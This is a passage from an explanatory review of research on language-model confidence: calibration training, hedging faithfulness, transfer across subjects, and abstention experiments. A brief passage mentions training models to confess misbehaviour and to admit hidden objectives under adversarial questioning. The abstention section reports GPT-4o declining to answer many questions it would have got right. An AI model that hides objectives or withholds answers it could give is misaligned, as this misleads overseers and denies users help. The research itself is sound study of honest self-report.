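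Reinforcement learning can run into the same shortage of low-confidence examples that spoiled the first Gemma experiment. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes. In a simplified version of the training, the push towards a confidence value equals how often the model writes it, multiplied by how far that value's expected reward exceeds the average reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% in 98% of its attempts and 30% in the other 2%. The push towards 30% is then about 0.008. If the model wrote each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 13 times as strong.

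When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model's calibration error fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise and it kept using only a few confidence values. On their final mathematics tests, though, the RLCR model averaged an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model. The training curves alone would suggest that the model learned little more than hedging. The final tests fit better with Tan and colleagues' finding that RLCR improved discrimination.

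Wang and colleagues then added a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. The target confidence for each attempt was halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that attempt. If the model solved a problem 30% of the time, a right attempt got a target of 65% and a wrong one 15%. RLCR training after this stage reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the mathematics tests and reduced the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086. On tests outside mathematics, the supervised stage alone cut the calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

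## Whether trained confidence carries over to new subjects and formats

Unfamiliar questions can help distinguish confidence based on a memorized track record from confidence based on the model's own state. Model B's rule of writing 90% for history questions and 15% for chemistry doesn't cover law. If it had instead learned to report how consistent its answers are, it could do the same for law. The models that Yax and colleagues trained tended toward reporting consistency, and their confidence followed it more closely the further a question was from their training data.

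Even a model that reads its own consistency perfectly might not stay calibrated on a new subject, because the same consistency can correspond to different accuracy in different subjects. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, give the example of a difficult academic test on which an answer that a model gives eight times out of ten might be right only 35% of the time. On easier questions, an answer given equally often could be right 80% of the time or more. So a model that reads its own state should keep its discrimination on new subjects, but its calibration may get worse. Good discrimination on a new subject doesn't prove that the model reads its own state, though, because general signs of difficulty, such as an obscure name or a long calculation, are also useful in many subjects.

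### From HotpotQA to six other datasets

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen 2.5 (7B) on 20,000 questions from the modified version of HotpotQA, which leaves out some of the relevant passages. They tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions, which include both relevant passages, and on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two kinds of mathematics.

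They also trained a separate classifier to judge the answers of a model trained only for correctness. The classifier started as a copy of the original Qwen model. It read the question and the full solution, then gave a probability that the answer was right.

| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other datasets | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
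| Untrained model | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR's discrimination was about as good on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as large on the others. The AUROC for the six datasets averages a separate score for each one, so a model that had learned only that obscure facts are harder than arithmetic would get 0.5.

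The model was overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, it got 12% right and had a calibration error of 0.34. With so few right answers, underconfidence can explain little of this error, so most of it must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA it got 91% right and had a calibration error of 0.30. By the same reasoning, most of that error must be underconfidence. The model's confidence evidently varied much less between datasets than its accuracy did.

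The overconfidence on SimpleQA may arise partly because SimpleQA requires answering from memory, while HotpotQA supplies passages. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that partial or outdated memory makes models much more overconfident than either complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence. This can't be the whole explanation, because the RLCR model also answered TriviaQA from memory, with a calibration error of only 0.06.

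Some of what the model learned was specific to its training data. Its AUROC was 0.80 on the modified HotpotQA questions and 0.69 on the ordinary ones. The higher score probably comes partly from noticing when passages are missing.

### What the classifier comparison can settle

If RLCR had taught the model to use only information visible in the text, a good enough classifier reading that text should do equally well. On HotpotQA the classifier trailed RLCR by 0.03, which is within the margin of error. It fell well behind on the other datasets except MATH-500, where RLCR scored 0.72 and the classifier 0.70. RLCR's lead was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems easier than those in MATH-500 (0.74 against 0.57), and on TriviaQA (0.73 against 0.57).

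We would expect this if RLCR used a signal that only the answering model has, but the two methods also differed in other ways. The classifier judged a different model's answers, and that model was less accurate on some datasets, including GSM8K (80% against 86%). The classifier also gave its probability without first writing an analysis of what might be wrong. Reading the answering model's own state didn't help by itself, since a linear probe on the last layer of the correctness-trained model did worse than the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere.

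When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on mathematics, the classifier beat RLCR on that subject, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. This fits the finding by Ashuach and colleagues that models' activations hold no private signal about their success in mathematics. On other subjects RLCR was ahead again, but only by 0.60 to 0.55. The classifier may have learned more of the quirks of its training questions, which would help it on mathematics and hurt it on other subjects.

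An outside predictor can also carry over well if its training is broad enough. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, most of them larger. On a dataset missing from its training, this copy separated right answers from wrong ones better than a predictor trained on that dataset, but it needed a correction fitted to 5% of the new dataset to match that predictor's calibration. Like RLCR, it kept its discrimination better than its calibration, although it was mostly predicting other models. *Would this change your answer?* found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves, but the training still improved their predictions on prompts from a new source.

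### Why RLCR carried over better

Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Writing about its doubts may help the model judge its answer. Its answers also keep improving during reinforcement learning, so it has to keep adjusting its confidence, which may make that skill more robust. Finally, the same model solves the problem and rates the answer, so the rating can use internal representations from the solving. Only the third reason involves access to the model's own state.

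The paper tested the effect of the written analysis by telling the RLCR model to skip it. On the six other datasets, the model's calibration error and Brier score both rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The classifier scored 0.24 and 0.27, so without the analysis RLCR had almost no advantage on these two measures. The paper doesn't report the AUROC for this test. The model had always written an analysis during training, so skipping it may itself have caused some disruption.

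The analysis is text that anyone can read. In one example, the model gave a wrong name for the 2018 winner of an oceanography award. It noted in its analysis that this person was not well known in the field, and it stated 25% confidence. The correctness-trained model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The first model's doubt was useful, but a reader who knew some oceanographers could have had the same doubt.

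Damani and colleagues also trained classifiers on RLCR's written output, with the stated confidence removed, and compared them with classifiers trained on solutions without analysis. The analysis helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but those with seven billion did about equally well with or without it. This suggests that a capable classifier can detect the same signs of error from the solution alone.

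Damani and colleagues also trained a model with the Brier penalty on its analysis and confidence alone, and its results help to separate the explanations. This model solved the problem, wrote an analysis and rated its own answer, but its AUROC was only 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.57 on the other datasets. Having the same model solve the problem and rate the answer is therefore not enough. Unlike RLCR, this training did not improve the answers alongside the confidence. It also began with a model that nearly always stated 90% or more, which they suspect was a poor starting point. Either way, RLCR's advantage seems to depend at least as much on how training proceeds as on a signal available only to the model itself.

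### Other models and other training subjects

Two other models also improved on new subjects. After RLCR training on the same HotpotQA questions, OLMo 2 (7B) had an average AUROC of 0.65 on other datasets, compared with 0.53 after training for correctness alone. Qwen3-8B had 0.71, compared with 0.62. Both models scored only 0.58 on HotpotQA itself. Errors are evidently easier to spot in some datasets than in others, so Qwen 2.5's nearly equal scores on old and new subjects don't show that its ability to spot errors carried over fully.

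Confidence trained on mathematics has carried over less well. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, average AUROC rose by 0.10 on mathematics tests but only from 0.66 to 0.69 on eight tests of other kinds. Calibration error on those other tests was 0.31, more than twice that on mathematics. When they added their supervised stage before RLCR, AUROC outside mathematics improved to 0.71 and calibration error to 0.18.

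Confidence adapted poorly even to harder mathematics. The trained model's accuracy was 39% lower on the MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. Adding the supervised stage raised the correlation between average confidence and accuracy from 0.77 to 0.96 across the mathematics tests and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the others.

Confidence training can also transfer in only one direction. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports that training on HotpotQA improved results on medical case reasoning, but that training on the medical cases did not improve results on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues' model trained on HotpotQA had a higher AUROC than their model trained on mathematics, even on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 (0.72 versus 0.67) and GSM8K (0.74 versus 0.63). The two models also differed in accuracy and in their instructions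 for writing the analysis, so the training data may not be the only cause of the difference. But the HotpotQA training deliberately withheld evidence, and a habit of looking for what is missing could be useful in many subjects.

The analyses from the mathematics-trained model were generic and rarely referred to particular steps, so Damani and colleagues added a short supervised stage before RLCR, using 500 more specific analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC after RLCR to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 elsewhere. But accuracy outside mathematics fell to 44%, partly because the model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this brought accuracy back to 50%, and the AUROC fell to 0.62. Some of the earlier discrimination may have come from these unrelated numbers, which would be easy to recognize as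 wrong.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A new subject changes both the topic and the difficulty of the questions. Repeated attempts at one task keep both the same, so the task can't explain why a model is more confident in its successful attempts than in its failed ones.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) made this comparison with agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. Qwen 2.5 (7B) worked on text-based household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation. At each step it stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and it received a reward, based on the Brier score, for how closely that confidence matched the outcome.

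Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. In the first three steps, the AUROC for telling tasks apart rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards, but only one of the four gains was statistically clear. The AUROC for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task went from 0.61 to between 0.59 and 0.66, with no clear gain under any version. Few tasks had both kinds of attempt, so this test could easily have missed a modest improvement.

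In a small test, training helped the model recognize hard tasks earlier. Before training, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task. After training, its confidence at that step gave some indication of which tasks it would fail. Calibration improved far more, but Hathidara attributes much of that improvement to the model learning how rarely it succeeds overall.

In a second simulation, TextWorld, the model did get better at telling apart attempts at the same task. Its AUROC for this rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, then the gain faded. Every attempt at a task begins with the same description, so at the first step the attempts differ only in what the model has just written, including its chosen action. Its confidence must have reflected something about that choice, which is closer to self-monitoring than recognizing a hard task is.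 But Hathidara trained the model anew for TextWorld, so this doesn't show that the skill transfers from one simulation to the other. A larger model with 14 billion parameters improved slightly on ALFWorld, from an overall AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73.

### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

If a model has a single internal estimate of how likely it is to be right, it should be able to use that estimate in more than one format. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it was given two questions, had to choose the one it was more likely to get right, and then answered both.

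GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B learned to imitate target responses, without a confidence reward. Each model answered every training question ten times. The target confidence for a question was the model's accuracy on questions where its answers agreed equally often, plus a little random noise. For the comparison task, the target was the question with the more consistent answers. The training questions covered academic subjects, mathematics and trivia, and the transfer tests covered common misconceptions, medicine and law.

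The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's average results on the three new subjects. The last column is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question it had answered more consistently.

| Training | AUROC of stated confidence | Chose the more consistent question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Stating confidence | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Comparing questions | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 |

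Each kind of training carried over to new subjects but not to the other task. Training on numbers raised the AUROC of stated confidence by 0.17 on familiar subjects and by 0.05 on new ones. It didn't improve the model's ability to pick the question it would get right (a change of 0.00, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.03). Training on comparisons didn't improve the stated numbers.

Training on both tasks raised the AUROC of stated confidence by a further 0.03 over training on numbers alone, and improved comparisons by 0.06 over training on comparisons alone. Llama's stated confidence also improved by 0.03 with joint training, but its comparisons fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

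Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. If training had improved a single estimate that the models use for both tasks, practice on either task should have helped with the other, but it did not. This is good evidence that confidence training does not produce a general ability to self-monitor.

It doesn't rule out a shared signal, because training may have improved only the last step, from signal to output. Someone who learns to convert a feeling of certainty into an accurate percentage hasn't necessarily become better at comparing two such feelings. One of the researchers' own results shows that these two abilities can differ. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw consistency, without converting it to the matching accuracy, its AUROC was about the same but its calibration error was 0.27 higher.

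The tasks also differ in timing, because the model states its confidence after answering but chooses between two questions before answering either. In Gemma, the evaluation behind stated confidence forms once the answer is complete, so nothing like it would be available when a model has only seen the questions. A fairer test would let the model answer both questions first and then choose.

Wang and colleagues used separate RLCR runs to train models to state confidence as percentages, as whole numbers from 0 to 9, or with the words "low", "medium" and "high". The AUROC on mathematics was 0.82 with percentages and 0.74 with words. These results show that a reward can train models to state confidence in several formats, but not that a model trained in one format could use another.

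### From numbers to admissions

A model can also report on itself by admitting that it did something wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI in which Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confession after the main answer. They rewarded honesty in the confession separately from task performance, so that admitting a failure would not lower the model's score. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

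That result doesn't show how well confessions would catch factual errors. A model's output often contains evidence that it broke an instruction, but a model that mistakes a wrong date for the right one can be completely honest and still have nothing to confess. Rewarding honesty makes a model more likely to report errors it has detected, but doesn't directly reveal errors it can't detect.

The same distinction applies to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained models to admit factual errors. Its 770 training examples paired each of 385 high-school questions once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The researchers had supplied the false answers, and the questions were easy enough that a capable model would usually recognize those answers as false. According to *Split Personality Training*,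 the habit carried over even to admitting hidden objectives under adversarial questioning. But this habit was a willingness to disclose, and the training gave the models little practice at finding mistakes they had made in good faith.

Models' willingness to report their failures may not last through further training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studied tasks where failure is objectively known and found that models' reporting of failed attempts was unstable during reinforcement learning that didn't reward it.

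## Whether hedging words follow the model's own uncertainty

Chatbots usually express confidence through words such as "probably" or "I think" rather than percentages, and a model may have learned these words as good manners. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives an extreme example from Classical Chinese, whose writers used "This foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. The paper also tested GPT-2 XL, an early model with no training on human preferences. The model assigned much lower probability to invented history than to real history, but it didn't write "perhaps" or "not sure" more often when questions were unfamiliar.

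Newer models hedge somewhat more when they are wrong. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without a key detail, such as the name of the chief whose tribe the model had to identify. For a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. They guessed on the rest, and 52% of these guesses were wrong, compared with 39% of their answers to the full questions. But they hedged wrong answers about as often on the incomplete questions (27%) as on the full ones (22%). Overall, three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

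Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings of hedged sentences to train a small program that converts wording into a confidence score. On obscure factual questions, the instruction to hedge raised the AUROC of these scores from 0.62 to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only from 0.50 (chance) to 0.53 for GPT-5.

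Misplaced hedges make people less likely to accept correct messages. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first hedged only messages they knew were wrong, and people's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%. When the researchers instead placed hedges using a measure of the model's own uncertainty, they also hedged some correct messages, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%.

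### Comparing wording with repeated answers

These results mostly concern whether hedges fall on wrong answers. Faithful uncertainty is expressed doubt that matches the model's own uncertainty about an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe how to measure it:

1. Ask the model the same question many times. Its own confidence in an answer is the share of these attempts that don't contradict it.
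2. Score how decisive the wording is, meaning how likely a reader would think the claim is from the wording alone. Another language model usually does this.
3. Subtract the gap between the two numbers from 1. If a response makes several claims, average their gaps first.

Suppose a model writes that a bridge "possibly" opened in 1894, and readers take "possibly" to mean 50%. In ten more attempts, the model gives 1894 five times. Its own confidence is therefore 0.5, which matches the hedge, so the hedge scores 1. The model then writes that a novel is "possibly" by Mary Shelley, but it names Shelley in all ten further attempts. Its own confidence is now 1, so the same word scores only 0.5 because it expresses a doubt that doesn't appear in the model's answers.

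If a model writes "probably" before every answer, the confidence this expresses can match its average accuracy, as model A's constant 60% did, but it doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence on each answer reveals the problem, as long as the model is surer of some answers than others.

To score a model on a whole dataset, researchers usually sort its responses into ten equal ranges of confidence, average the scores within each range, and average the ten results. This gives the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. Because every range counts equally, a model that is usually sure can't get a high score just by always sounding sure. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and they treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence.

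A model that always hedges can get a higher cMFG than one that always sounds certain, even though neither varies its wording with its confidence. If a model writes "possibly" before every answer, and "possibly" counts as a confidence of 0.5, the gap between 0.5 and the model's own confidence averages 0.25 across the ten confidence ranges, so its cMFG is 0.75. That would beat most current models, so a score near 0.75 is not enough to show that a model's hedges vary with its confidence.

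### Reporting doubt instead of removing errors

Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. They think models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they don't know. They conjecture that models may never be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to withhold only the wrong ones.

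They simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to estimate how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. The confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 that they found in published work on factual questions. To reduce wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would then answer about 41% of the questions, and about one in eight of those answers would still be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of its right answers, and that share falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95.

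If a model has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, withholding them all prevents about 40 errors but also loses about 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the right answers and warns the reader that any of the 100 might be wrong. It is also easier for the model, which only has to match its words to its own uncertainty. A model may be able to detect that it might have given a different answer even when it can't tell that its answer is wrong.

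Hedging an answer instead of withholding it leaves the reader to handle the trade-off between usefulness and trust, which Yona and colleagues say hedging removes. The reader can check a hedged answer or use it where a mistake would do little harm. But a reader who ignores every hedged answer loses the same right answers as if the model had withheld them.

A report that faithfully reflects a model's uncertainty can also mislead. If a model names the same wrong city in every attempt, the faithful wording is "certainly", which gets the maximum faithfulness score of 1. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. If training concentrates a model's answers on one option, right or wrong, faithful hedges will also reveal fewer of its errors.

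Some researchers think models contain a signal of truth that better probes could extract, and that the search for it should continue. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such signal covers every obscure fact. The probes Sarfati and colleagues used on forecasts also had AUROCs far below 0.95.

Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could imitate faithful uncertainty with a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure.

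### Teaching hedges from a model's own answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, turned the measurement into a training method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They had a model generate ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a dataset mostly about obscure people and works. For each answer, a program counted how many of the other nine contradicted it and converted the result into a phrase. A confidence of 80% to 90% became "very likely", 40% to 55% became "possible", and 10% to 20% became "almost impossible".

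Another language model then inserted the phrase into the answer, or the program added it as a separate sentence at the end. The original model then trained on all the hedged answers, including ones it had given only once. The method never checks whether an answer is right. After training, the model hedges without having to answer the question repeatedly.

The table shows cMFG on new PopQA questions.

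| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | Trained, phrase at the end | Trained, phrase woven in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

With the phrases woven into its answers, the larger OLMo model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

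These scores are close to the 0.75 that a model could get by writing "possibly" every time, but the trained model's hedges varied widely. On PopQA, the larger OLMo model called 34% of its answers "impossible", 20% "almost impossible", 16% "somewhat doubtful" and 7.5% "very likely". If it had assigned these phrases at random, its cMFG would have been about 0.63. It scored 0.78, so its hedges followed its confidence, though imperfectly.

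The phrases can make a tentative answer sound more like a denial. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This wording follows from the scale, which treats an answer the model rarely repeats as an improbable claim.

In the printed examples, the woven-in phrase comes before the name, so the model expresses its level of doubt before it writes its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma evaluates an answer once it is complete. A phrase at the end could draw on that evaluation, but phrases placed there scored worse. Eikema and colleagues suggest that woven-in phrases are easier to learn because they read more naturally. The model may also base its hedges mostly on the question, such as how obscure a film is.

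The hedges don't depend only on the question, because the model hedged differently when it answered the same question more than once. When asked who directed *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "very likely" in one answer and a different name "almost impossible" in another. But the model writes the hedge before the name, so the hedge may influence which name it gives.

Tao and colleagues used a similar method to train Qwen3-8B on hedges that matched how much its repeated answers varied. This raised the AUROC of its wording from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of common search questions. On the obscure questions of SimpleQA, training raised it only from 0.48 to 0.58, while telling the untrained model to hedge raised it to 0.66.

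### Rewarding a model's judgement of its own confidence

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models with a reward instead of examples. The models state a confidence from 0 to 1 after every sentence. The main reward depends on a squared gap, as in RLCR, but here it is the gap between the stated confidence and the model's own consistency. Smaller rewards encourage right answers, confidence that matches accuracy, and the correct format.

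The model writes 32 responses to each question, and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The model also rates, from 0 to 1, how confident it is that the numbers in each response match its internal confidence. A program compares this self-rating with the share of sentences whose number was within 0.1 of the measured consistency. When a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage over the group by 2 − d², where d is the gap between the self-rating and that share.

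Suppose all the numbers in a response are accurate. If the model rated that response 0.9, d is 0.1 and the multiplier is 1.99. If it rated the response 0.2, d is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.36. Both responses get extra weight, but the one rated 0.9 gets more because its rating is closer to its actual accuracy. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier.

Liu and colleagues scored the results with a revised cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

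| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-ratings | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-ratings | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, with numbers rewritten as words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt that encouraged faithful hedging.

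Scores stayed high on mathematics and science even though the reinforcement learning used only 2,000 PopQA questions. Before that, however, each model had supervised training on 1,800 responses drawn from all ten datasets and labelled with the measured consistency. Without this supervised stage, Qwen's average score was about 0.69, so some of its success on other subjects came from having seen examples of them.

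The large gain from self-ratings doesn't prove that the models judged themselves well. A model that rates every response 0.9 would get a multiplier of 1.99 if all the numbers in a response are accurate and 1.19 if none are. This strengthens the reward for accurate numbers even though the self-rating contains no information. Repeating the training with every self-rating fixed at 0.9 would show how much the model's own judgements contribute. Liu and colleagues report that the self-ratings became more accurate during training, but a constant 0.9 would also become more accurate as the responses improved.

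A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, adds the hedging words, which the training doesn't teach. It rewrites the finished answer using a list of phrases suited to each stated confidence number and a description of the desired style, so developers can change the style without repeating the training. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons on four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness.

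But Gemini has no access to the internal state of the model that answered. It would write "possibly" for the same number even if that number came from a table listing confidence by topic. The wording therefore adds no evidence of self-monitoring beyond what the number provides. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also adjusts hedges after the model has answered, and its calibration is limited by the quality of the confidence signal it receives.

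A high cMFG doesn't show that the number itself comes from self-monitoring, because the model could predict its own consistency from features of the question. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Scoring decisiveness by how readers interpret a phrase may misjudge a model that uses words in its own way. If a model writes "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure, its hedges mislead readers at first but become informative once they learn the code. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such codes in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's own confidence, estimated from repeated answers, over all sentences containing that phrase. If a model had a usable code, each phrase would have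 about the same average in every dataset, and different phrases would have clearly different averages.

A phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well within a dataset but less well across datasets. For GPT-5, the two differed by 0.11 when they came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when they came from different ones. For several models, the averages were higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so the same "perhaps" could signal more confidence on an easy subject than on a hard one.

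The models' average confidence was also similar from one phrase to another, even though their confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. For example, if the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 20% of it, the averages typically differ from the mean by about 0.14.

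Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall for Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, the presence of a hedge is therefore much more informative than the choice of hedge.

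*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a clearer link between hedges and accuracy. Answers from a Qwen model were right 80% of the time when it wrote phrases like "I am confident", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers had no hedge word, and only 59% of those were right.

Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that tells a model it has excellent awareness of its own uncertainty. Earlier work found that such prompts make hedges more faithful as people read them. But the prompt made the phrases' averages more alike in all four models tested. For Llama 3.1 (8B), their standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

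Training can give phrases a more definite meaning. Eikema and colleagues repeated their method with a list that used "maybe" and "good chance" in place of phrases such as "possible" and "quite likely". The cMFG was 0.80, about the same as before. Readers would still have to give the phrases the meanings used in training. Tao and colleagues point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% to one person and 70% to another.

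## Whether confidence decides when a model answers or abstains

A model that abstains instead of hedging decides for itself what to do with a doubtful answer. If confidence guides that decision, the model should withhold the answers it is least sure of, and withhold more of them when the penalty for mistakes is higher. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments did both. The models in this section were not specially trained to base abstention on confidence, so any connection between the two comes from their ordinary training.

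### Four phases with the same questions

The most detailed evidence that confidence guides abstention comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published by Kumaran and four colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and told the models to reply with only a number.

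In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers, and the researchers measured their confidence in two ways before abstention was possible. One measure was the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. The other was stated confidence, which the model gave on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain" after seeing its own answer.

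In the second phase, GPT-4o got the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, more often when its first-phase confidence had been low. A drop of 10 percentage points in that confidence raised the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor, including how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs, how easily a search found relevant text, and the question's topic and wording.

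Abstaining improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on the questions it answered. Its right answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions, and its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, so it lost about 53% of its right answers while avoiding about 63% of its wrong ones. By comparison, the accuracy of Koriat and Goldsmith's students rose from 47% to at least 76%.

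Response competition could also explain abstention in this design, as in the dolphin experiment. Abstaining was one of five options, so a model might choose it just because none of the four answers had a high probability. The option probabilities would then predict abstention even if the model never assessed its answer. But in all four models, stated confidence predicted abstention beyond what the option probabilities predicted, and response competition doesn't readily explain that.

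In the third phase, the researchers tested whether confidence affects abstaining by steering Gemma's activations. They built the steering direction from 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 other questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

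Gemma's activations contain a direction that controls abstention, but it may not represent confidence alone. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how strongly Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, so the direction may partly represent the choice to abstain. In their statistical analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the answers, and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But Gemma abstains whenever the abstain option has the highest probability, so the movement of probability is almost the same as the decision. Steering also had a much larger effect on how often Gemma answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer. It was right on 59% of its answers when it answered a third of the questions, and on 54% when it answered 93%.

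In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence affected its choices about as much as the threshold did. The researchers fitted a decision rule to these choices to estimate GPT-4o's own threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. This was about 54% when the stated threshold was 0%, and about 99% when the stated threshold was 80%, so GPT-4o was too cautious at both levels. Its own threshold rose by only about 0.56 points for each point the stated threshold rose, while DeepSeek's rose almost one for one.

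### When a wrong answer costs more

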